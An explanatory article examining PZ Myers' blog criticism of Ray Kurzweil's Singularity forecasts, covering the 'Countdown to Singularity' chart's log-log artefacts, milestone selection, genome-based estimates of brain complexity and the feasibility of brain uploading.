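# PZ Myers' criticism of Ray Kurzweil's exponential forecasts and the Singularity

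## Kurzweil's forecasting method and how Myers came to attack it

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has forecast since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and since 2005 that the Singularity will follow by about 2045. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist who writes the blog Pharyngula, attacked these forecasts in a series of posts between 2009 and 2015. Myers argued that Kurzweil's curve of accelerating progress depends on which events are plotted, that exponential growth does not show when anyone will understand the brain, and that belief in the Singularity rests on faith.

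Kurzweil made his name by inventing software that could read printed text in almost any typeface, a reading machine for blind people and a music synthesiser. His forecasts reached a wide public through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept the same predicted dates. *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (Fortune, November 2026) described him as a futurist, a researcher and an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces, and quoted his view that human thought will "expand exponentially" through machines.

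Myers was an associate professor at the University of Minnesota, Morris, when the quarrel began. In *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), he describes working on zebrafish brains a few hundred microns long and examining them at length under the electron microscope. The tissue must first be killed and preserved, and much of his impatience with forecasts about the brain comes from knowing how much that preparation destroys. In the same post he writes that he is "not anti-AI" and expects great advances.

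### Kurzweil's argument, step by step

Kurzweil's argument starts from the fact that a fixed sum of money buys exponentially more computation as the years pass, which he expects to continue. According to Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), an article about the book, a $1,000 PC of that year had enough power to emulate an insect's brain, and a machine about a billion times more powerful would match a human brain. On the doubling trends of the time, $1,000 would buy such a machine in about twenty years.

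In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil extended the pattern beyond computers to any technology whose information content can be measured, including human biology. *The Singularity Is Near* charts the cost of DNA sequencing, magnetic storage, the number of Internet hosts and the resolution of brain scanners. He attributes all these trends to the law of accelerating returns, under which evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next, as when engineers design a new processor on computers that run the previous one. He means the law to cover living things too, so one of his charts runs from the origin of life to the personal computer.

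Kurzweil's forecast depends on software as well as hardware, although Washington Monthly summarized his thesis as if computing power were the only obstacle to real artificial intelligence. In an interview that Econlib (2005) excerpted, he predicted "a full understanding of the methods of the human brain", which would enlarge the toolkit for building AI. Reverse-engineering the brain, in this sense, means working out how it operates well enough to reproduce its principles in a machine. Brain uploading, which is far more demanding, means copying a particular person's brain into a computer simulation in enough detail to reproduce that person's mind. Kurzweil expects both, but his 2029 forecast relies only on reverse-engineering for the software.

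In Kurzweil's forecast, machines then take over the work. He told the same interviewer that they will share knowledge and skills at electronic speed and design their own successors, which will accelerate progress further. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than a hundred.

Such a number follows from Kurzweil's view that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. Counting each decade of the century at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives half that. Both totals assume the doubling, so neither is evidence for it. "Years of progress" also has no unit, unlike a count of transistors. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a blog post on an earlier version of the claim, objected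 that Kurzweil had not made clear what "progress" meant, and that if it meant human knowledge or well-being the number had to be wildly wrong.

Kurzweil's dates have barely moved. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, traces the 2029 forecast to 1999, and in September 2026 ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil still held to it and thought human intelligence could increase a millionfold by 2045. The 2045 target is harder to pin down than the 2029 one. Earlier writers had used "singularity" for the arrival of machines cleverer than people, after which prediction fails. Kurzweil's definition is vaguer, as *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* points out, and a period of very rapid change has no clear starting date. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon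 Valley's leaders were already declaring a turning point in November 2026.

### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it is N₀ × 2^(t/d). With a doubling every two years, it is 32 times its starting size after ten years, about a thousand times after twenty and about a million times after forty. A quantity that grew linearly, adding its starting amount every two years, would be only 21 times its original size after forty years. Kurzweil regularly complains that other forecasters assume linear growth when the growth is exponential.

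However, knowing only that growth is exponential tells us very little about how large something will become. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, remarked that a penny in the bank today does not mean a million dollars in the retirement fund in twenty years. At 5 per cent a year, the penny grows exponentially but becomes a little under three cents. To become a million dollars, it would have to double every nine months. Both accounts follow the same formula, so the saver needs to know the starting amount and the doubling time.

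In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling at a regular pace. The version that became Moore's law puts the interval at about two years. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin wrote that the number of transistors on a typical circuit had risen from under a thousand to hundreds of millions in forty years (republished in *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin, 2026). That fits the two-year figure, since twenty doublings multiply a quantity by about a million.

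Kurzweil projects much faster growth than this. In the oral history he expected computers to become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. That takes thirty doublings, or one every ten months. Over the same period, Moore's law gives a factor of roughly 6,000 at two years per doubling, and about 100,000 at eighteen months, the fastest pace Quiggin mentions. The gap arises because Kurzweil measures computation per dollar, which also gains from faster and cheaper components, and because he expects the doubling time itself to keep shrinking. Moore's law is well documented, but it supports only part of the forecast that people usually base on it.

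### A trend, its continuation and its extension

People arguing about Kurzweil tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a quantity has grown exponentially, that it will continue to, and that its growth can be used to predict when something else will happen, such as the invention of a thinking machine or a cure for ageing.

Hardly anyone contests the record for computing. *Singularity missed* (2024), a blog post hostile to Kurzweil, calls Moore's law "not disputable". Myers does not dispute it either, and in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) he readily grants a second trend, the rapid improvement in DNA sequencing. There is more doubt about how general the pattern is. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near* praises the book as a wake-up call for readers unused to exponential change, but suggests that Kurzweil may have picked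 examples that fit his law, since plenty of technologies have broken it. Quiggin's own copy of the book took six weeks to reach him in Australia from its American publisher, about as long as a steamship would have needed a century before, while anyone with an Internet connection could download many books in minutes. He adds that people who work on computers easily mistake their fast-moving sector for the whole economy. He reports the singularitarian answer that slow cars will not matter once minds can travel as data, but this answer assumes the conclusion.

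Whether the trend will continue depends on physics and engineering. No exponential trend can go on forever, and Quiggin noted in 2005 that at the current rate transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years. The industry's plans then covered two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. Kurzweil needed a billionfold gain, so the remaining factor of ten million had to come from technologies that nobody had yet built. Kurzweil replies that transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, so something else will replace integrated circuits. This argument from precedent is reasonable, though weaker than a measurement, and people had often predicted the end of Moore's law too early.

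Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on the extension to other things, and Myers concentrates his criticism there. For example, Kurzweil's computing chart labels certain speeds as equivalent to the brain of an insect, a mouse or a human. *Singularity missed* asks how anyone arrives at these equivalences, and gives the usual defence, that the labels may slide left or right along the curve without changing the date by much. The arithmetic of this defence is sound on Kurzweil's assumptions. If he has underestimated the brain a thousandfold, matching it would take ten more doublings, or about eight years at ten months each. Steep exponential growth can therefore make up for large errors of quantity, but it does not help if the difference between a fast computer and a mind is not a quantity of computation, or if nobody knows what to run on the computer.

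DNA sequencing shows the same gap in biology. Machines read the order of the letters in a genome ever more cheaply. Myers writes that explaining how that sequence gives rise to a living cell is a different problem, which biologists are not close to solving in detail and which reading more letters will not solve. The falling price of sequencing is therefore good evidence about its future price, but much poorer evidence about when biologists will have a theory of the cell.

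One can accept much of Kurzweil's picture and still doubt his forecasts. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on Skepticblog, argues that Kurzweil's account of technological progress is broadly right but very hard to apply to any single technology, because hurdles and breakthroughs arrive unpredictably. The post takes a position between the two men's. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, takes a similar view in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepts that superintelligent machines and uploaded brains may exist in a century but thinks them less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

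Kurzweil continues to extend the method. In July 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reported his forecast that AI and molecular biology would bring people to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Scientists were interested but far from convinced. The forecast depends on how many healthy years medicine adds each year, which a record of cheaper computing does not measure.

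### The posts

Myers came to all this piecemeal, usually because something he had just read annoyed him.

- 2009: Kurzweil's chart of milestones leading to the Singularity. Myers objected to the choice of biological events, with a comparison to the ancestry of cows that *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), another blogger's post, quotes.
- 17 August 2010: reports that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade, with an estimate of the necessary code based on the size of the genome. The technology site Gizmodo republished the answer by Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*.
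- 21 August 2010: Kurzweil's reply, which said that he had given two decades, not one, and that Myers had misread the point about the genome. Myers answered that the date had never been his complaint.
- 14 July 2012: a post by the blogger Chris Hallquist on brain uploading, which described slicing a preserved brain, scanning the slices and building a simulation from the scans.
- 19 October 2015: an exchange in the *New York Times*. The neuroscientist Kenneth D. Miller argued that brain uploading was out of reach for any foreseeable future, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that it would very probably arrive within a century or two.

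Myers' posts of 2009 and 2010 address Kurzweil by name, while those of 2012 and 2015 do not mention him and argue against uploading in general. An obstacle to copying one person's brain molecule by molecule need not prevent people from building a machine that uses the brain's general principles, or quite different ones. Myers himself says in 2015 that people might some day build something as complicated as a brain, but he rules out an exact copy.

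All of these are blog polemics. Myers calls Kurzweil a "kook" and a "pseudo-scientific dingbat" in the first post of August 2010, and in the second he compares futurists like Kurzweil to Criswell, an American television psychic famous for wrong predictions. Kurzweil's reply was milder, but he still wrote that Myers "obviously does not understand" information theory. According to Quiggin's review, the blogger Daniel Davies had already mocked Kurzweil in 2005, offering to outbid him by predicting that everyone would also get a pony, a joke that reappears in the title of Myers' 2012 post. The insults shaped how people read the exchange, but they are not evidence for or against any of the forecasts. When Gizmodo's editors republished the first post, they wrote, "Personal attacks aside, he makes some strong points."

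## The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

The chart that Myers attacked in 2009 appears in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* under the title "Countdown to Singularity". It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present. Kurzweil takes the line as evidence for his law of accelerating returns, since both biological and technological milestones fall on it.

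The chart is a log-log plot, in which each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten. An ordinary scale would be useless here because, on a metre-long axis covering four billion years, recorded history would occupy about a thousandth of a millimetre. But a logarithmic scale hides large errors. If an axis spans ten powers of ten, doubling a value moves its point by only 3 per cent of the axis. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a blog post about the chart, calls such plots "extraordinarily forgiving" for this reason.

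### Where the milestones come from

Kurzweil's web page *Countdown to Singularity* lists his sources. They include research papers on traces of early life in Greenland rocks, a Jurassic relative of the mammals, and the last common ancestor of living primates. For recent events, they include an encyclopedia of technology and a museum's computing timeline. Such sources can establish when an event happened, but not why Kurzweil chose it over others.

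Other charts in the chapter use lists of events that Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected a few years earlier. Modis drew on Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a museum timeline and a list from the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, among others, and condensed them into "canonical milestones". *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints the 27 that Kurzweil used. They run from the formation of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995.

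Modis rejected the conclusion Kurzweil drew from his data. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) argues that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Modis expected milestones to start arriving less often before 2045.

### Which events count

Kurzweil's chart counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as separate steps. *Is the Singularity Near?* quotes Myers' objection that "we can find similar taxonomic divisions in the cow lineage". Myers asked whether cows had been on course to the Singularity too.

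The objection works because biologists classify animals in groups within groups. The first even-toed hoofed mammals lived roughly 55 million years ago, the first members of the cattle and antelope family roughly 20 million, and the first aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, roughly 2 million. Farmers domesticated cattle about 10,000 years ago. The gaps shrink from 35 million years to 18 million to 2 million, but nobody concludes that the evolution of cattle was accelerating. Tracing a living species' ancestry through ever narrower groups is likely to produce a similar series.

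This preference for our own ancestors is especially strong in Modis's list of the most important events since the galaxy formed. Eight consecutive entries, from 28.5 million to about 106,000 years ago, concern only apes and humans. One of them is the first orangutan, which is an odd choice for such a list.

Kurzweil follows the line of evolution that produced technology. He could defend this choice by saying that he wants to explain technology, and it would be reasonable for a history of technology's ancestors, but it does not show that evolution as a whole has sped up. Some ways of counting give the opposite result. The physicist Alexander Panov, whose own list of turning points Korotayev analyses, notes that all the modern phyla of animals, the broadest groups such as molluscs and arthropods, appeared within a few tens of millions of years in the Cambrian explosion. If new phyla were the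 measure of progress, most of the progress in animal evolution would have happened half a billion years ago.

Myers' cow comparison addresses only the biological part of the chart. In 2006, a blogger at Technology Liberation Front criticized the later part because Kurzweil treats the telephone, electricity and radio as one event. Each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer, and three separate points about fifteen years apart would not fit the line. The blogger thought major inventions had come fairly steadily since the industrial revolution, one every fifteen or twenty years.

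Modis also combined events, explaining that his dates generally represent an average of clustered events. His entry at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion with the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over a span of more than 200 million years. His entry at 100 years ago combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, which arrived within a few decades. Splitting the older cluster would have created several relatively short gaps deep in the past, where the gaps must be long to fit the line.

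The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points to fit his curves. Lanier (2001) showed in *Postscript Re* how easy this is. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars probes, and conclude that space exploration was dying out. An optimist could plot American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle and the movements of the 1960s, and predict a moral singularity in about 1969, which did not happen.

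Lanier also argued that a trend can be real and still stop. Dinosaurs grew larger and larger, perhaps exponentially for a time, but a forecast that their descendants would be as big as the universe would have been wrong. This objection would apply even if Kurzweil had chosen his milestones impartially.

### Why the line comes out straight

Suppose someone compiling a history of the world names one event for each factor of ten in age.

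| Years before the list was made | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The last event on the list happened 100 years ago. On a log-log plot, the four points make a perfect straight line, and they would do so whatever the events were, even volcanic eruptions.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), another blog post, derives the general rule. If a list-maker spaces events evenly on a logarithmic timeline, each event is *r* times as old as the next, where *r* is constant. An event of age *T* is then followed by one of age *T*/*r*, so the gap between them is *T*(1 − 1/*r*), a fixed share of *T*. A gap proportional to age gives a line that rises at 45 degrees on a log-log plot. Changing *r* moves the line up or down but doesn't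 change its slope. Modis's 27 milestones cover a little over nine powers of ten, so on average each is about 2.3 times as old as the one after it.

The gaps between events in such a series add up to the time left before the list was made, so the line always converges on that date. Technology Liberation Front imagined someone drawing the chart in 1906 with the printing press, steam engine, railway, telegraph, telephone and radio. The shrinking gaps would have suggested that humans were going to transcend biology in about 1945.

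A log-log plot produces the sloping line only if the listed events become denser towards the present, either because change has accelerated or because list-makers pay more attention to recent times. Events exactly a century apart would give a flat line, with no convergence. The axes also limit where points can fall. The next event on a list cannot come later than the present, so a gap can never be longer than the age of the event that begins it. Points can therefore stray far from the line only by falling below it, when two listed events occurred close together long ago. Combining neighbouring events removes just those points.

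List-makers have obvious reasons to favour the recent past. A person in 1600 would have named as many momentous events in the previous hundred years as we would for the twentieth century, but a modern list-maker reduces most of them to "the Reformation". We have also lost most of the record of small inventions in the Stone Age. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because a blogger made up the 1906 list a century later. A proper test would use chronologies that people wrote in earlier centuries.

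Real acceleration may still account for part of the pattern. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), an earlier post on the same blog as the derivation, finds that Modis's milestones and world population rose roughly in proportion over the last two thousand years. More people have more ideas, so milestones could have become more frequent without any law of accelerating returns. The author calls the data "very squishy" and suspects that selection produced the longer pattern, which goes back to the beginning of the universe. If population is the cause, the acceleration should fade as population growth slows.

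### A hyperbola, not an exponential

Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential, but his chart shows a different kind of curve. An exponentially growing quantity becomes enormous without ever becoming infinite, since it has a finite value at every date. It makes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A straight line on a log-log plot is a power law, and Korotayev found that the canonical milestones fit an especially simple one. If *t* is the calendar year, the number of milestones per year is about

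2 / (2029 − *t*)

This curve is a hyperbola. It gives one milestone per thousand years in the year 29, one per century in 1829, two per year in 2028 and an infinite rate in 2029. So the chart has a true mathematical singularity, unlike the exponential growth in Kurzweil's account. The formula also expresses the list-maker's rule from the previous section. If the gap between milestones is half an event's age, the rate is two divided by that age.

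The date in the formula happens to match the year in which Kurzweil expects human-level AI, but only the last few milestones can determine it. Moving the end point by thirty years barely changes its distance from the invention of agriculture, 11,000 years ago, and makes no detectable difference to its distance from the first flowering plants. Modis counted the milestones' ages back from 2000, so a curve fitted to them will reach its limit within a few decades of that year.

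Korotayev does not expect an infinite rate of progress, or even a very large acceleration. He thinks the date more likely marks the point when change starts to slow. World population is a precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to population growth that became infinite in the 2020s, but growth slowed long before then.

### Extending the line to the present

Kevin Drum, who wrote Washington Monthly's 2005 article on the book, agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming. But he noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. When he continued the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart, which was plainly not happening.

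Kurzweil replied by email that "it is not valid to extend the line". He wrote that the log-log plot only shows that a process accelerated in the past. A logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot extend into the future because it never reaches zero. He said forecasters should use a linear time axis and check that the trend will not reach a limit. He said he had done both, with a chart of how quickly the public adopted the telephone, television and mobile phone, and a study of the physical limits of computation.

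Kurzweil is right about the axis, but Drum extended the chart only through thirty years that had already happened, and the pattern that had supposedly held for billions of years failed there. Kurzweil's reply also means that the chart cannot be used to count down to a future event, despite its title, "Countdown to Singularity". Technology Liberation Front thought Drum was a little unfair but made the same complaint about the title.

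Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, drew a broader conclusion from Drum's extension. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he argues that a plot of this kind always places the singularity at the time it is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had made one in about 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later because people still believed they were living through a singularity, which he considers a permanent illusion.

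Kelly overstates this by applying it to any log-log graph, since no date, including the present, would stand out if the events were evenly spaced. He is right about charts like Kurzweil's, on which time runs backwards from the present and the gaps shrink with age. His argument also applies to exponential curves on ordinary axes. These always seem to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge, but adding ten years and redrawing the chart to fit flattens the steep part and creates a new one. Modis makes the same point about the "knee" of the curve, where growth seems to become explosive, which Kurzweil believed we were approaching. When Modis plots one exponential at four vertical scales, the knee moves from time 70 to time 7.

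Kurzweil also answers this in his email to Drum. He accepts that an exponential never reaches a mathematical singularity, but says it "does reach fantastic levels eventually". He chose 2045 in the book based on such a level, projecting that the machine intelligence produced that year would be about a billion times greater than all human intelligence when he was writing. The projection and the comparison between computers and brains are open to doubt, but the threshold is fixed, so it does not move forward each year with the person drawing the graph. Kelly's argument therefore refutes the chart and the talk of a knee, but not the calculation behind 2045.

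### Do fifteen lists make the pattern independent?

Kurzweil's best defence against the charge that he selected the events is that other people selected them. His book, published four years before Myers' criticism, plots fifteen lists from different sources on one chart, and they follow roughly the same line.

The lists are much less independent than they look. Modis had collected fourteen of them, and only Sagan's gave dates for the whole period from the big bang to the Internet. Modis added the dates to Boyer's list himself, and another list consisted of his own guesses. He writes that the other twelve lists heavily biased these two. One of the weaker sources was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was an average that Modis had calculated from thirteen of the others, so it was not independent of them.

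Panov's list is much better evidence for Kurzweil's side. He compiled it in Moscow at about the time Modis was working in Geneva, and Korotayev established that neither knew of the other's work and that their original lists had no sources in common. The two men often disagreed about which events mattered. The origin of life is the only milestone they gave roughly the same name and date, and their lists barely correspond between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet their curves are almost identical, with Panov's becoming infinite in 2027 and Modis's in 2029.

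Korotayev concludes that Panov and Modis both found a real regularity in the history of the planet. But we would also expect their lists to have the same spacing, despite containing different events, if the curve came from the way people compile such lists. The two men may share a habit of spacing, and comparing independent lists can cancel out individual errors but not a shared bias. Both worked at the start of the twenty-first century and wanted to connect the origin of life to their own time. Panov puts none of his 20 turning points in the first 2.5 billion years after life began and eight in the last 12,000 years. Modis puts nine of his 27 in the last 11,000 years.

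Predictions are a better test, because the forecaster makes them before knowing the answer. Modis returned to his data about twenty years later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend had implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next one in about 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The absence of milestones he reported is only weak evidence against the exponential trend, because he was judging his own forecast and had no fixed rule for what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast could count smartphones, gene editing and deep learning as milestones from the same decade.

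Measured trends in computing do not have this weakness. Engineers can count the transistors on a 1975 chip and a 2005 chip by the same rule, and the count does not depend on how recent the chip is. Kurzweil can give up the milestone chart and keep these records, along with the forecasts he bases on them, but he would lose his main evidence that the growth of computing continues a process as old as life. That continuity was his reason for expecting the growth to outlast any particular technology.

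## Forecasting when the brain will be understood

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 depends on deriving the software from the brain, so researchers would need to work out how the brain operates by about then. He discussed this at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reported the talk and a calculation that made the task look manageable.

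Kurzweil's calculation starts from the human genome's 3 billion base pairs. Each pair carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Because the genome is highly repetitive, he thought lossless compression would shrink it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, and at 25 bytes a line, those 25 million bytes come to a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, head of the computational neurobiology lab at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

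Myers attacked the premise, in Ganapati's wording, that "The design of the brain is in the genome". He argued that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools, with conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape during development as cells interact, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. A programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate all of development to get a brain.

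One of Myers' examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he said Kurzweil would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. That number is unfairly low, because the sequence that codes for RHEB takes 138 bytes and most of the repetition that makes the genome compressible lies outside such sequences. But Myers' point, that biologists could not have worked out what RHEB does from its sequence, does not depend on the number. They learned that it activates one protein complex that helps to control growth and inhibits another by altering one molecule and measuring what happened to others.

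Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one. He also said he had never offered the genome as a method of reverse-engineering the brain. He had used it as one of several arguments against people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, because the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with the cerebellum repeating a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times and the cortex repeating a more complicated module about a billion times.

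In his second post, Myers compared this with counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Even a perfect emulator of the chip would not include the games. On repetition, he agreed that the cortex's pyramidal neurons share a common form, but said that each one is unique and that the genome does not specify the differences.

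### What the genome limits

Kurzweil was right about more of this than Myers acknowledged. A process that follows fixed rules can turn a short description into something that looks enormously complicated, but anyone with the description and the rules can reproduce the result, so specifying it takes no additional information. Development adds information only from sources outside the genome, such as experience and random molecular events.

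The genome also depends on a living cell to read it, which undermines Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code. His 25 million bytes would be enough only if the cell and the laws of chemistry were already in place. A programmer would have to supply both, or discover principles of brain function that make them unnecessary.

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Ganapati gives the cortex 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses. Recording which neuron each synapse leads to would take about 35 bits per synapse, or more than a million times the size of the uncompressed genome in total. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador later called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and argued that genomes must encode rules for wiring a brain. Myers' remark about pyramidal neurons is consistent with this, since chance and experience must produce any differences the genome doesn't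 specify.

Kurzweil did account for experience, telling the summit that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it. The same news story put the memory needed to run such a simulation at 3.2 petabytes, more than 100 million times the size of his supposed design. *sciam blog article*, a post on a mailing list, makes a similar comparison with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The poster expects AlphaGo's learning algorithm to be many times shorter than a description of the program after millions of games. Myers' comparison with the Intel chip is weaker here, because people write and install a computer's software, whereas a brain acquires much of its own by learning.

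The neurologist Steven Novella, whose *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* is closer to Myers's view, objects that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. He suggests, "to be generous", that Kurzweil meant the difference between a generic human brain and the brain of PZ Myers. On that reading, the limit is defensible for the brain's design but hardly constrains the finished brain. Novella also thinks the argument from repetition works best for the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field. Researchers have made the most progress with regions like this because they are the easiest.

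Even a correct limit on the length of a design would not show how long people will take to find it. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, though Andrew Wiles's proof is a little over a hundred pages long.

### A date without a baseline

Myers said he did not care whether Kurzweil had meant one decade or two. He wanted to know why Kurzweil had not said 5 years or 50. Kurzweil had given no measure of what people know about the brain, what they need to know or how fast they are learning it.

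An exponential forecast requires these numbers. If researchers have a fraction *f* of the knowledge they need, and their knowledge doubles every *d* years, they will have all of it after *d* × log₂(1/*f*) years. The table applies this formula to some invented starting points.

| Share of the necessary knowledge in 2010 | Complete if it doubles every 5 years | Complete if it doubles every 10 years |
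|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2043 |
| 1% | 2043 | 2076 |
| 0.01% | 2076 | 2143 |

Every date in the table assumes exponential growth, and Kurzweil gave no reason in the exchange to prefer one over another. Nobody has a unit for measuring how well the brain is understood, whereas the owner of Myers' penny can look up the balance and the interest rate. Researchers can count published papers or recorded neurons, but either count could double without anyone understanding memory twice as well.

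The target is just as unclear. Kurzweil promised an understanding of the brain's basic principles of operation, and Novella points out that Kurzweil could claim success at almost any time, perhaps already in 2010.

Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science, had described the same habit two years earlier in *Singular Simplicity*. He complained that singularitarians apply the curve of Moore's law to biotechnology and the cognitive sciences. His example was the brain-machine interface. People could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought in 2002 and 40 in 2006, or about five letters (he seems to have allowed eight bits per letter). Enthusiasts concluded that this kind of communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. However, two measurements cannot show which curve the growth follows. A straight line through Nordmann's figures gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential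 gives about 1.4 million.

Nordmann thought the real obstacle was the concentration that users needed to send each bit. Removing this obstacle would require much more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. Engineers have since avoided part of the problem by decoding the movements people attempt when they try to speak. In 2023 a Stanford team's implant turned a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. That is less than half the speed of ordinary conversation but far faster than the straight-line forecast.

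Novella explains why better tools might not bring faster understanding. The genome project suited Kurzweil's method because the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first. In other fields, each improvement may be much harder than the one before. Novella supposes, purely for illustration, that each extra 1 per cent of improvement is ten times harder than the last. If tools doubled in power every two years, each extra 1 per cent would then take about 6.6 years, so exponentially improving tools would produce linear progress.

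He cited speech recognition as an example of a technology with diminishing returns, but deep learning transformed it within a few years. A problem can suddenly become easier when someone finds a new method, so a confident late forecast is as hard to justify as a confident early one.

### Copying one particular brain

Myers' later posts concern brain uploading. He objected to the 2012 plan to slice and scan a preserved brain, arguing that no method can preserve a whole brain in a lifelike state. Chemical fixatives take hundreds of milliseconds to work even on small specimens, and the cells start to degenerate in that time. Slamming tissue against a block at the temperature of liquid helium freezes it in a tenth of a millisecond. But a human brain is more than 100,000 microns across, and this method gives excellent preservation only within 5 microns of the surface. At a depth of 20 microns,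 ice crystals have already disrupted the tissue.

How much this matters depends on what a scan needs to record. Researchers routinely trace neurons and synapses through chemically fixed tissue, so the wiring survives much better than Myers' account suggests. His case is stronger for the other things he wanted recorded, which were the concentration of ions in every compartment and the state of rare molecules in every synapse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) notes that electron microscopy shows very little about a synapse's molecules, including the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly it acts. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and those patients can wake with their memories, so long-term memory does not depend on preserving the brain's electrical state at one instant.

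Myers made a plain mistake about simulation speed. The paper under discussion said that a simulated brain could think faster on faster hardware. Myers replied that this would disrupt the timing neurons depend on. A reader signing as Andrew G. pointed out that the interactions between neurons are also part of the simulation. If one signal takes 10 simulated milliseconds and another takes 1, a computer that runs ten times faster shortens both tenfold, so the signals still arrive in the right order. He added that holding a simulation to real time is harder than letting it run freely.

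Myers answered that the brain would then need a sped-up model of the whole universe, or it would be stuck in a sensory deprivation tank. The reader agreed that it would need a simulated body and surroundings but said these could be far simpler than the brain. A fast simulation would have a timing problem only when dealing with the outside world, which would seem very slow.

In the same discussion Myers explained that he demanded molecular detail because the slice-and-scan plan skipped understanding the brain. Researchers who modelled a region by its inputs and outputs, as some were doing with parts of the hippocampus, would not need to know what every molecule was doing. This is close to Kurzweil's position. *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, a blog post about brain emulations, quotes him denying that he wants to simulate an entire brain "bottom up" without understanding how it processes information.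 He proposes to study each type of neuron and how the brain's modules connect, then use the methods this reveals to build intelligent machines. His proposal partly answers Myers' complaint in 2010 that he had not explained how reverse-engineering would proceed, but it gives no reason to expect the work to take twenty years.

Miller, whose argument Myers quoted at length in *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, discussed uploading in the 2015 *New York Times* exchange. He wrote that the best connectome so far covered a piece of tissue with 1,700 synapses, while a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. His "wild guess" was that a whole-brain connectome would take centuries. Even that would not be enough, since a synapse's strength changes both within milliseconds and over years. He compared using a single fixed strength to describing air traffic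 by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

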